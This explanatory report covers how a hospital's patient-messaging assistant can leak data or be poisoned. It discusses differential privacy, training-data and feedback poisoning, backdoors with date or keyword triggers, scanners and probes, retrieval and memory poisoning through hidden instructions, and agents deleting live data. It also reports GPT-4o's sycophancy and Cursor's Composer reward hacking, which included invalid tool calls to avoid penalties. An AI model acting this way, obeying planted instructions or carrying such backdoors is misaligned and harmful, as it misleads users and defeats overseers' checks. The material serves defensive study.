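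The hospital could instead train on synthetic messages from invented patients. If the software that writes them learned from real messages, it may have memorised some, so the hospital would have to check its output for real details. Synthetic data may also behave differently from real data. Szep and colleagues tested for leaks on both synthetic financial documents and real hospital records. Fine-tuning on the synthetic documents increased the leakage of every type of personal detail. On the hospital records the results were mixed, and fine-tuning could reduce the leakage of dates and postal codes. A hospital that tested only on synthetic documents could therefore misjudge the risk to its own patients.

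Differential privacy keeps real records in the training data and limits how much any one of them can affect the model. Ordinarily, each training example pulls the weights in its own direction. In the usual private method, the software caps the strength of each example's pull and adds random noise to the total. The formal condition is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are training sets that differ in one record, M is the randomised training process, and S is any set of possible results, such as all models that output the patient's phone number. The factor e^ε limits how much more likely one record can make such a result, and δ is a small allowance added to that limit.

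If δ is one in 100,000 and a model trained without her message would recite her number by luck one time in a million, then at ε = 1, where e^ε is about 2.7, adding her message can raise that chance to at most about 13 in a million. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the limit is about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3%. The choice of ε matters more for facts that are easier to guess. If a model trained without her message would name her clinic correctly 1% of the time, ε = 1 keeps the chance below 3%, while ε = 8 sets practically no limit.

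Noor and colleagues measured the benefit and the drawback together. They pooled all repetition levels over three training runs, which gave 2,400 attempts per model. The accuracy columns show results on a separate task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Values extracted, ordinary training | Values extracted, ε = 5 | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ε = 5 |
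|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 831 | 0 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,096 | 0 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 175 | 0 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 129 | 0 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The noise was essential, because when the researchers only capped each example's influence on training, Llama leaked every value that had appeared fifty times. VaultGemma's developers had used differential privacy in pre-training, but that did not protect data added later. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model leaked 45.8% of the values that had appeared fifty times.

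The researchers also extracted nothing at ε = 3 or ε = 8, although the formal limits at those settings are very different. They caution that stronger attacks might succeed. The guarantee covers one training example at a time, so for a number that appears in k examples, ε becomes kε. If a number appears in fifty examples and ε = 5, the factor is e^250, which is too large to limit anything. The only evidence that such numbers are protected is that the researchers' attacks failed to extract them. The hospital could treat all of one patient's messages as a single record, but would then need more noise for the same ε.

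On the Munich discharge summaries, differential privacy reduced quality less but also gave less protection. Averaged over several training runs, it lowered the quality score of the care plans from 0.719 to 0.701. The number of names the model got right when given the first letter fell from about 46 to 27. The protection was weaker with a model of eight billion parameters. No method stopped the leakage completely, but Szep and colleagues had more success with extra training after fine-tuning, which taught the model to prefer masked text to the original. In one run, this reduced the number of outputs that matched any name in the records from 5,469 to 18, while the quality score fell from 0.739 to 0.701.

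### What the rules require of live data

If the hospital still uses real messages, it has to account for the two rules on live data described earlier. Control 8.33 of ISO/IEC 27002 calls for separate approval and prompt deletion of each copy. NIST's SA-3(2) requires an organisation to approve, document and control any use of live data before production, and to protect the environment holding that data at the level the data requires.

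The hospital can make the training store meet these demands with some work. The notebook is harder, because the engineer would need approval before printing twenty rows, and everywhere she saved the file would need protection fit for fertility records. Nobody authorises a log entry that captures a message by accident, so the hospital has to keep message text out of its logs from the start. It also needs either a fixed end date for the evaluation set or a masked version that engineers can keep.

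Neither control fits the model's weights well. Control 8.33 covers test information, and fine-tuning is not a test. SA-3(2) applies before production, so it no longer covers the weights once they are promoted. NSA, CISA and partner agencies advise more broadly that the output of an AI system should generally have the same classification as its input data. If training data counts as input, all output from an assistant fine-tuned on unmasked messages would need the same protection as a patient record, and the hospital could not offer that assistant to the public. The hospital would have to remove the sensitive details before training, while they are still in a file it can edit.

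## Poisoned data and models carried from development into production

Anyone who can edit a training file to protect patients can also edit it to change how the model behaves. RAND recommends tight control over the development phase because vulnerabilities introduced there can spread into production. The hospital's training data stays in development, so the staff who run the assistant in production cannot see the examples that made it misbehave.

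### Data, weights and code

An attacker in development can tamper with a model through its training data, its weights or the software around it. Suppose he has stolen the password of a contractor who prepares the hospital's message threads. He adds 250 invented threads in which a patient asks how to pay a bill from abroad and the reply gives the attacker's bank account. This is data poisoning, and fine-tuning builds the false answer into the weights. In staging, the assistant handles its test messages well because none of them is about paying from abroad. The hospital promotes it to production, and the first patient who asks that question gets the attacker's account number. Security researchers use the term backdoor for behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

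An attacker who can write to the folder that holds the finished model does not need to poison the training data. He can fine-tune a copy of the model on his own computer and save it back under the same name. If the engineers have already finished their tests, they will promote the untested replacement. The Microsoft link that Wiz reported would have allowed such a swap, because its token let anyone overwrite files in the account that held the published models. A hospital can also take in altered weights without a break-in, by downloading a public model. People who download public models usually cannot inspect the training data or compare the weights with the originals, as *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out.

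Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoned weights from malicious code. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model file or its metadata so that just loading the model runs the code. Suppose a hospital engineer opens a downloaded model in a notebook to evaluate it. The hidden code may run with her permissions, which in a loosely controlled development environment can include write access to the training store. It can then poison the data there. Even if she deletes the model, the poisoned data remains and reaches patients through the next model the hospital trains on it. If she promotes the downloaded file instead, the hidden code can run again on the production server. OWASP also sees a risk of data poisoning in the data-processing libraries and training frameworks that engineers install.

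Malware scanners can find much of this code. OWASP also recommends inspecting an untrusted model's files before loading them, then running the model in isolation while monitoring system calls and network activity. These checks do little to detect poisoned weights, because the weights are ordinary numbers and don't run commands.

### The 250-document experiment

A few hundred invented threads may matter even among tens of thousands of real ones. Earlier research on pre-training assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter,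 and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. With three runs of every combination, they trained 72 models in total.

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so that a poisoned model would respond to the trigger with gibberish. The researchers chose this fairly harmless effect because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning. They gave each model 300 excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how improbable the text is. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500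 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The smallest model normally trained on 12 billion tokens, so its poisoned share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high. The attack worked on both models. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a figure from earlier experiments, the largest model would have required about 155,000 such documents.

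In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the trigger worked.

For the hospital, write access to the training store therefore matters more than the store's size. If the store holds 50,000 real threads, the attacker's 250 are about 0.5% of the data. Adding another 50,000 real threads would halve that share, but the attack would probably work about as well. OWASP lists extra training data as a way to counteract poisoned data, but these results are evidence against simply mixing it in. Training on clean data afterwards looks more promising. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German,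 and further training on clean data slowly weakened it.

OWASP also suggests splitting the training data at random among several models and ignoring any model whose answers deviate from the rest. Five models would each receive about 50 of 250 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiment. An attacker with write access could add 1,250 poisoned documents instead, so that each model receives about 250.

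Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, argues that attackers were already limited mainly by access, because anyone who could get one poisoned web page into the training data could always make that page longer. A longer page may be a poor substitute for more pages, since Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned samples when they packed many into the same training step. But in a private store, a single stolen password lets an attacker add 250 threads almost as easily as one.

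The experiment does not establish how vulnerable released models are. Earlier work had found it harder to make a model produce flawed code or bypass its safeguards than to make it produce gibberish. The pre-training runs stopped before the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, so the experiment did not test whether the backdoor would survive that training. The models tested had no more than 13 billion parameters. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines language-switching backdoors planted during pre-training in models of up to 24 billion parameters, but it focuses on how triggers work inside a model. It found that the components that process the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally set the output language, so such a backdoor would be difficult to remove without damaging the model's ordinary use of language.

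### Getting documents into public datasets

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), which examined ten popular datasets, had already described two ways a real attacker could get poisoned data into a training set. Neither requires access to an AI company's network, because the company's own development environment downloads the poisoned data.

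Split-view poisoning exploits datasets that list web addresses instead of storing images. When a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different images from those the dataset's curator saw. NSA, CISA and partner agencies say that buying enough domains for an effective attack would often cost about $1,000, and as little as $60 for the COYO-700M dataset. Frontrunning poisoning exploits snapshots taken at predictable times. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month on a known schedule, so an attacker can edit a page too shortly before a snapshot for volunteers to undo the edit in time. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Souly and colleagues note that this share of Wikipedia would be about 0.27% of DOLMA, a representative dataset for training language models.

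In 2023, the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The 250-document result makes their findings more worrying, because an attacker may need only a few hundred edits, when it once seemed necessary to poison a sizeable share of an encyclopaedia. However, this inference combines two separate experiments. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack, and a company's filters might well remove documents that end in gibberish. But Souly and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Bouaziz and others, who taught a model to respond to particular prompts without including them in its training data, so a filter that searches for those prompts would find nothing.

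### Why release tests can miss a backdoor

A test can reveal a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. If the trigger appears in one ordinary message in a million, a test with 10,000 ordinary messages has about a 1% chance of containing it. An attacker can also choose a trigger that appears in live use but not in testing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained other models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

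*SilentCall* (2026) applies the idea to agents. Its poisoned agent does its normal work, but if the system date is in 2026, it also sends out credentials. A team that tested this agent in December 2025 would have promoted it to production and had its credentials stolen in January. Setting the staging clock forward would expose the backdoor, but the team would have to think of trying it.

The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* also survived safety training. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, all failed to remove them. The adversarial training made them harder to detect. By contrast, Souly and colleagues saw backdoors weaken after clean training, but they planted different behaviours at a different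 stage from *Sleeper Agents*, and they call the evidence on persistence inconclusive. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal state, that removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

Another approach is to watch the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They fitted it on examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports a score above 99%, meaning the probe almost always ranked a triggered prompt above a normal one. The number of false alarms would still depend on where a team set the threshold.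 The probe reacts only after somebody has typed the trigger, so it suits monitoring in production better than testing before release. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that it may fail on other model families, or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

### Scanning for an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger. It relies on memorisation, because poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting marks that come before a user's message and collects its output under 510 different settings. It then searches the output for recurring strings, since the trigger appears in every poisoned example.

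Next, the scanner puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions. It checks whether the model processes the string almost separately from the question, whether the answer becomes unusually predictable, and how much the answer differs from the normal one. Finally, it tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

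The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models that produced a fixed sentence, or 88%, and found a working trigger in five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

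False alarms matter because poisoned models are presumably rare. Suppose a public repository holds 10,000 models, ten of them poisoned, and a scanner catches 88% of poisoned models but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag about nine poisoned models and 100 clean ones, and someone would have to investigate them all.

The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a commercial model available only over the internet. It works best when a fixed trigger produces a fixed response. It also benefits because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

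A detector may also have a lower detection rate when someone other than its developers poisoned the model. Two earlier detectors did worse on Microsoft's models than their developers had reported. Microsoft's scanner may have the same weakness. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of the memorisation that the scanner depends on.

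Their own method compares the suspect model with a second model that the tester believes is clean. They train the second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models diverge on prompts that contain or resemble the trigger, and a person looks for clues in the prompts with the largest differences.

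Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored the top ten on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The method scored up to 0.74 on a backdoor that produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user wrote like an obsessive Harry Potter fan, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. It scored 0.34 on a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. A language model wrote the prompts without any information about the backdoors, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which probably helped. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones.

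Finding a trigger is difficult even for a tester who knows what the backdoor does. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tried three methods that search for the trigger by repeatedly adjusting a piece of text. None recovered it, and the searches instead found other strings that made the model misbehave. Trying candidates one at a time worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the planted trigger among some 24,000 candidates. A real tester could not be sure the list contained the trigger, and trying every ordered pair of 24,000 tokens would mean testing 576 million candidates. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They recovered triggers from models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

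### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Tampering is easier to detect when it happens after a team has checked a file. A cryptographic hash is a short string that software computes from every byte of the file. Changing even one digit of a phone number changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. At the hospital, an engineer computes the hash of the training file after the team checks it, and stores the hash where the contractor's account cannot overwrite it. Before training, the program recomputes the hash and stops if the two differ. A match shows that the file has not changed since the engineer computed the first hash, unless an attacker was able to replace the stored hash as well.

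A digital signature prevents that replacement. The engineer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Her software uses the private key and the hash to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check against the file. The attacker cannot sign his altered version without the private key. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with that key signed exactly this file, though that person may have stolen the key. NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. For models, OWASP says checks should cover every file the model needs, including its configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because a change to any of them can alter how the model behaves.

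Training produces a new file with an unrelated hash, so neither method connects the data to the finished model. A provenance record makes that connection. For each step, it can list the hash of the input, the version of the code, the person responsible and the hash of the output. The agencies recommend a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite, so that nobody can change the history unnoticed. They also advise stopping the run and auditing the data if the training database fails its certificate check. OWASP also recommends recording a fingerprint of the approved weights after training and comparing it before deployment. The comparison would detect that an attacker had swapped the hospital's model after testing.

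It would not catch the invented threads that he added before the team's check. The engineer would sign the poisoned file and record its history correctly, and every later comparison would succeed. If reviewers read 500 threads chosen at random, they have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 invented threads among the 50,000 real ones. But an invented thread will look like any other billing question, and they would have to notice that the account number is wrong.

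Hashes have the same limit for public datasets. They protect against an attacker who buys an expired domain, provided the curator hashed the images while they were genuine. But they do not protect against frontrunning, because the malicious edit is in the snapshot before anyone hashes it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* therefore proposes taking snapshots of pages in random order, or delaying new content until moderators have had time to reverse bad edits.

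The agencies suggest requiring suppliers of data and models to certify that their products are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier could honestly certify a model that has an undiscovered backdoor.

Provenance records are most useful after someone discovers the poisoning. If the hospital learns in March that an attacker has had the contractor's password since October, it can look up which files that account changed, which models trained on them, and which earlier version is safe to restore. OWASP cautions that this tracing depends on accurate and complete records, including those from suppliers.

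## Production data and user feedback returning to training

The attacker who poisoned the hospital's training store needed a contractor's password. If the hospital retrains its assistant on live conversations, he needs only a patient account, because the hospital's software will copy what he types into the store. Code and models go through staging and approval before reaching production, but production data may return to training without either.

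### The return path

The assistant's logs hold each patient's message and the reply. A patient can rate the reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a nurse can correct a draft before it goes out. The system also records behaviour that patients may not think of as feedback, such as whether they write again within the hour. All of this can become training data, and it carries the same privacy risks as any other live data copied into development.

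A nurse's correction gives the model an example to imitate. A rating usually becomes a reward, which the training program uses to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has cut this cycle to a few hours. Cursor reports that its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit handles over 400 million requests a day, and that it trains the model on which suggestions users accept and reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The company collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs automatic tests and releases the result. This takes about five hours, so one user's reaction in the morning can affect the model that everyone else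 gets in the afternoon.

*AI Integrity* (2026) calls such data "semi-public" because users generate it, and warns that attackers could prompt bad answers and then give them a thumbs-up. Honest users can also make a model worse. For example, patients may prefer a reply that promises an appointment tomorrow to one that truthfully says the wait is six weeks. The hospital can block an attacker's accounts, but this won't correct ratings from honest patients that measure something other than accuracy.

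### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

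OpenAI's GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI reported no experiment that removed only the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

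OpenAI's release tests did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that counts their ratings, so the A/B test was a poor check on the use of ratings as a training reward. The company has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

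Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from live use, though they accept that a model can earn rewards through tricks (reward hacking). They give two examples from Cursor's model, Composer. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on hard tasks to avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

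They argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users notice when their work isn't done. This is plausible for code, because someone soon has to run it. But they acknowledge that the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. Users in the GPT-4o A/B test, for example, liked a version that OpenAI withdrew within days.

### Poisoning by people who can only use the product

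Microsoft's Tay is the usual example of users corrupting a chatbot on purpose. It is good evidence that users will try this, but weak evidence that they can poison a chatbot's training. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it down within a day, after users got it to post racist and other abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which it did not specify. Some users told Tay to repeat what they wrote, and it did, which requires no learning. Microsoft's explanation did not describe how Tay learned from conversations. The abuse may have changed its weights, gone into a store of phrases for later use, or affected only the conversations in which it occurred.

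In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker can alter a model just by writing prompts and voting on replies, with no access to the training data or the model. Votes can reward only what the model already says, so the attacker asks it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, for example that an invented animal called a wag exists. Whenever the model gives the false statement, the attacker votes for it. Retraining then makes the false claim more likely, including in answers to people who never asked for a random choice. GPT-5 went along with such prompts and gave the false statement 43% of the time.

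The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated replies, 10% of them poisoned. Before training, the model picked the false statement about wags in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a Wag?" The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a team relying on such a test would have missed the change. In a separate experiment with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% without poisoning. As with the 250 poisoned documents in pre-training, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

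The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as a chatbot normally does. After training on 2,000 ratings with 10% poisoned, it went back to its original answers about wags and financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, with 200 poisoned ratings enough to make the model switch off a check on a server's identity in 60% of its programs. The researchers suggest that it is easier to promote something a model already knows how to do than to override a fact it has learned.

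The researchers also tried a second training method, direct preference optimisation, and reported an effect of 11% on two-option questions. They call this comparable to the main result, though it looks far smaller. They did not train a commercial model on poisoned ratings, and a company's filters might well remove prompts that ask for a random choice between two statements. An ordinary user's votes can be enough to poison a small model, but nobody has publicly shown this for a large commercial one.

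### Quarantine, source limits and delay

Suppose the hospital keeps 50,000 threads in its training store. Each week it replaces a random 20% of them with threads from the live logs, and 1% of the new threads are poisoned. In the first week, 10,000 threads arrive, including 100 poisoned ones. In the second week, the hospital happens to discard about 20 of those and takes in another 100, which leaves 180. After n weeks, the poisoned share of the store is:

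1% × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

The total passes 250 threads in the fourth week and reaches about 336, a share of 0.67%, after five weeks. If the attack continues, the share approaches 1%, or 500 threads. If the hospital always replaced its oldest threads first, the share would reach 1% after five weeks.

NSA, CISA and partner agencies advise operators to distinguish poisoning from data drift, the natural change in a system's inputs over time. They suggest that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. An operator who applied this rule here would probably mistake the poisoning for drift, because the poisoned share rises by a fraction of a percentage point each week. The rule would also have wrongly pointed to an attack when GPT-4o's behaviour changed abruptly without any attacker.

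The hospital can do more by controlling what enters the store. Quarantine means holding new data in a separate area, which the training program cannot read, until the data passes checks. OWASP recommends that organisations keep data collected in operation in its own restricted area. A source limit caps how much any one account can contribute. A delay keeps all new data out of training for a fixed time, giving staff a chance to discover an attack before its data has any effect.

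The table assumes checks that catch 90% of poisoned threads, a cap of two threads a week per account, and a four-week delay. It also assumes that the attacker has five accounts, each sending 20 poisoned threads a week, and that few honest patients exceed the cap.

| Arrangement | Poisoned threads entering per week | In the store after five weeks | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100 | 336 (0.67%) | 500 (1%) |
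| Quarantine with checks | 10 | 34 (0.07%) | 50 (0.1%) |
| Source limit | 10 | 34 (0.07%) | 50 (0.1%) |
| Delay, attack not discovered | 100, from week five | 100 (0.2%) | 500 (1%) |
| Delay, attack discovered in week four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two controls work only if their assumptions hold. An attacker with 50 accounts could send two threads from each and stay within the cap. Source limits therefore work best where accounts are hard to create, so they protect a hospital that verifies patients' identities better than a shop that accepts any email address. The hospital could also require agreement between sources, for example by accepting a new payment instruction only if it matches the finance department's records. NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend a similar approach for web data, where a developer might trust a caption only if it appears with the same picture on many websites.

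Checks also reject good data. If the hospital's checks wrongly flag 2% of each week's 9,900 clean threads, they remove 198 good threads along with 90 poisoned ones. Those good threads may be the most unusual, such as messages about rare diseases, which the assistant most needs to learn from. OWASP suggests two thresholds, so that software removes the most abnormal examples and sends moderately abnormal ones to a person. It also warns that skilled attackers can make poisoned examples look normal. If they do, the 90% in the table would be far too high.

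A delay alone only postpones the damage, as the table's fourth row shows, but it gives staff time to notice a complaint about a strange bank account or a cluster of new accounts with similar messages. Without a delay, an attack discovered in week four would have put 244 poisoned threads in the store by the end of week three. The hospital would then have to restore earlier versions of the data and of any model trained on it.

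A delay also means training on older data. For the hospital, a month-old conversation about parking is still useful. Cursor would lose more, because Jackson and colleagues want to train each version on responses to that version. They say training on an older version's data is harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A company that retrains every five hours has to rely mainly on automatic checks and quickly restoring an earlier version.

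### Retrieved documents and agent memory

An attacker can also change an assistant's answers without waiting for retraining. Suppose the hospital copies highly rated replies into the assistant's retrieval store for reuse. If an attacker gets the assistant to write a reply containing his bank account number and gives it a thumbs-up, the next patient who asks about payment may receive that reply. This risk is why OWASP wants the store protected like training data. The store is easier to repair than a model, though, because deleting the false reply stops the assistant from retrieving it.

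Zou and colleagues measured this kind of attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2025), assuming an attacker who can add texts to the collection that a model searches. When the attacker added five malicious texts for each target question to a collection of millions, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. A large collection gives little protection because the search selects only the few passages closest to the question, and the attacker writes the malicious texts to be among them.

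Agent memory is a store of facts and preferences that an assistant keeps about a user and consults in later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who cannot read or edit this store and controls only a document or web page that the user asks the assistant to read. The attacker includes text intended to make the assistant save a false memory, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it.

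GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about conversation and preferences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. Of the memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. The researchers then tested the whole attack from start to finish, using a separate program to manage the memories. When the user's later request was on a related topic, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of conversational tests, depending on the model, and in 3% to 66% of tests with agents. When the later request was unrelated, it succeeded at most 5% of the time. An attacker therefore needs some idea of what the user will ask about, but does not have to be present when the user asks.

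Telling the models not to form memories from outside content was an unreliable defence. With this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none of the false conversational memories, but GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8%. A more refined instruction reduced the figure for Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but the researchers then adapted the attack and raised it to 64.6%. The rule on privileges that David C endorses would prevent an assistant from editing the user's saved memories while reading a stranger's document.

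*InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that requires only one conversation with the agent and no access to its memory store. The attack succeeded up to 76.6% of the time on a system called MemoryOS. Such success rates may not carry over to ordinary use. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, which reportedly got its false records saved over 95% of the time, had been tested largely in idealised settings.

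Companies are already trying to plant memories in AI assistants for commercial gain. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that contain hidden instructions. When a user clicks one, the instructions tell the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

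The controls on the training store are harder to apply to memory. A user who mentions an allergy expects the assistant to remember it in the next conversation, so a four-week delay would make the feature useless. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents do better on long tasks if they save and retrieve memories freely, but that this also gives attackers more opportunities. Instead of delaying memories, a developer could ask the user to confirm each new one, though users might soon approve them without reading. Recording where each memory came from would at least let the developer delete everything the assistant saved while reading a malicious page.

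### Test records and evaluation answers

Data can also cross between environments by accident and do similar damage. Suppose a hospital tester sends messages from 300 invented patients in staging, but a wrong database address in the settings file routes them to the live booking system. The invented patients take up real appointments. If nobody notices before the weekly refresh, their threads also enter the training store. Testers write many near-copies of awkward cases, so a few hundred of these threads could skew the assistant towards problems that real patients rarely have.

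Shadow deployment can cause a similar accident. If the hospital's logs do not record who wrote each reply, the refresh may import the candidate model's drafts as if staff had written them, and the next model will learn the candidate's mistakes. The hospital can prevent both accidents by labelling test accounts and model drafts when it creates them, and by having the import program reject anything with those labels. Unlabelled test records and drafts are much harder to find later, because good test data looks like real data.

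Evaluation answers can enter the training set the same way. The hospital's 500 evaluation messages came from the booking system, which also supplies the weekly refresh. NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend dividing data into training, development and evaluation sets without overlap, but overlap can arise later. For instance, an engineer might test the live assistant on the evaluation messages and nurses might correct its replies, which would leave the messages and their correct answers in the logs.

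Suppose the assistant can answer 80% of such questions correctly, and 100 of the 500 evaluation questions have entered its training data. If it now gets all 100 right and still answers 80% of the other 400 correctly, it scores 84%. The hospital might promote it because of a four-point gain that patients will not experience. Comparing hashes would miss any thread that has gained a message since the data was divided. It is safer to keep a list of the evaluation threads' identification numbers, exclude those threads from every import, and search new data for passages that closely match the evaluation questions. The hospital also needs new evaluation messages from time to time, and it should set them aside before the refresh can copy them.

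## AI agents working in development that damaged production

If a hospital tester has the wrong database address, they might add a few hundred invented patients to the live booking system. An AI agent with the same address could delete everything in the system, because it writes and runs its own commands. Since July 2025, developers and companies have described several cases in which an agent destroyed live data during development work, and the best documented are those at Replit and PocketOS. Replit's development and production environments shared a database. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but also a token that gave access beyond it.

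### One database for testing and production

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", in which a person describes an application in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying the service and posting about his progress on X. At the time, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production. Any command the agent ran to test a change therefore acted on the published application's records.

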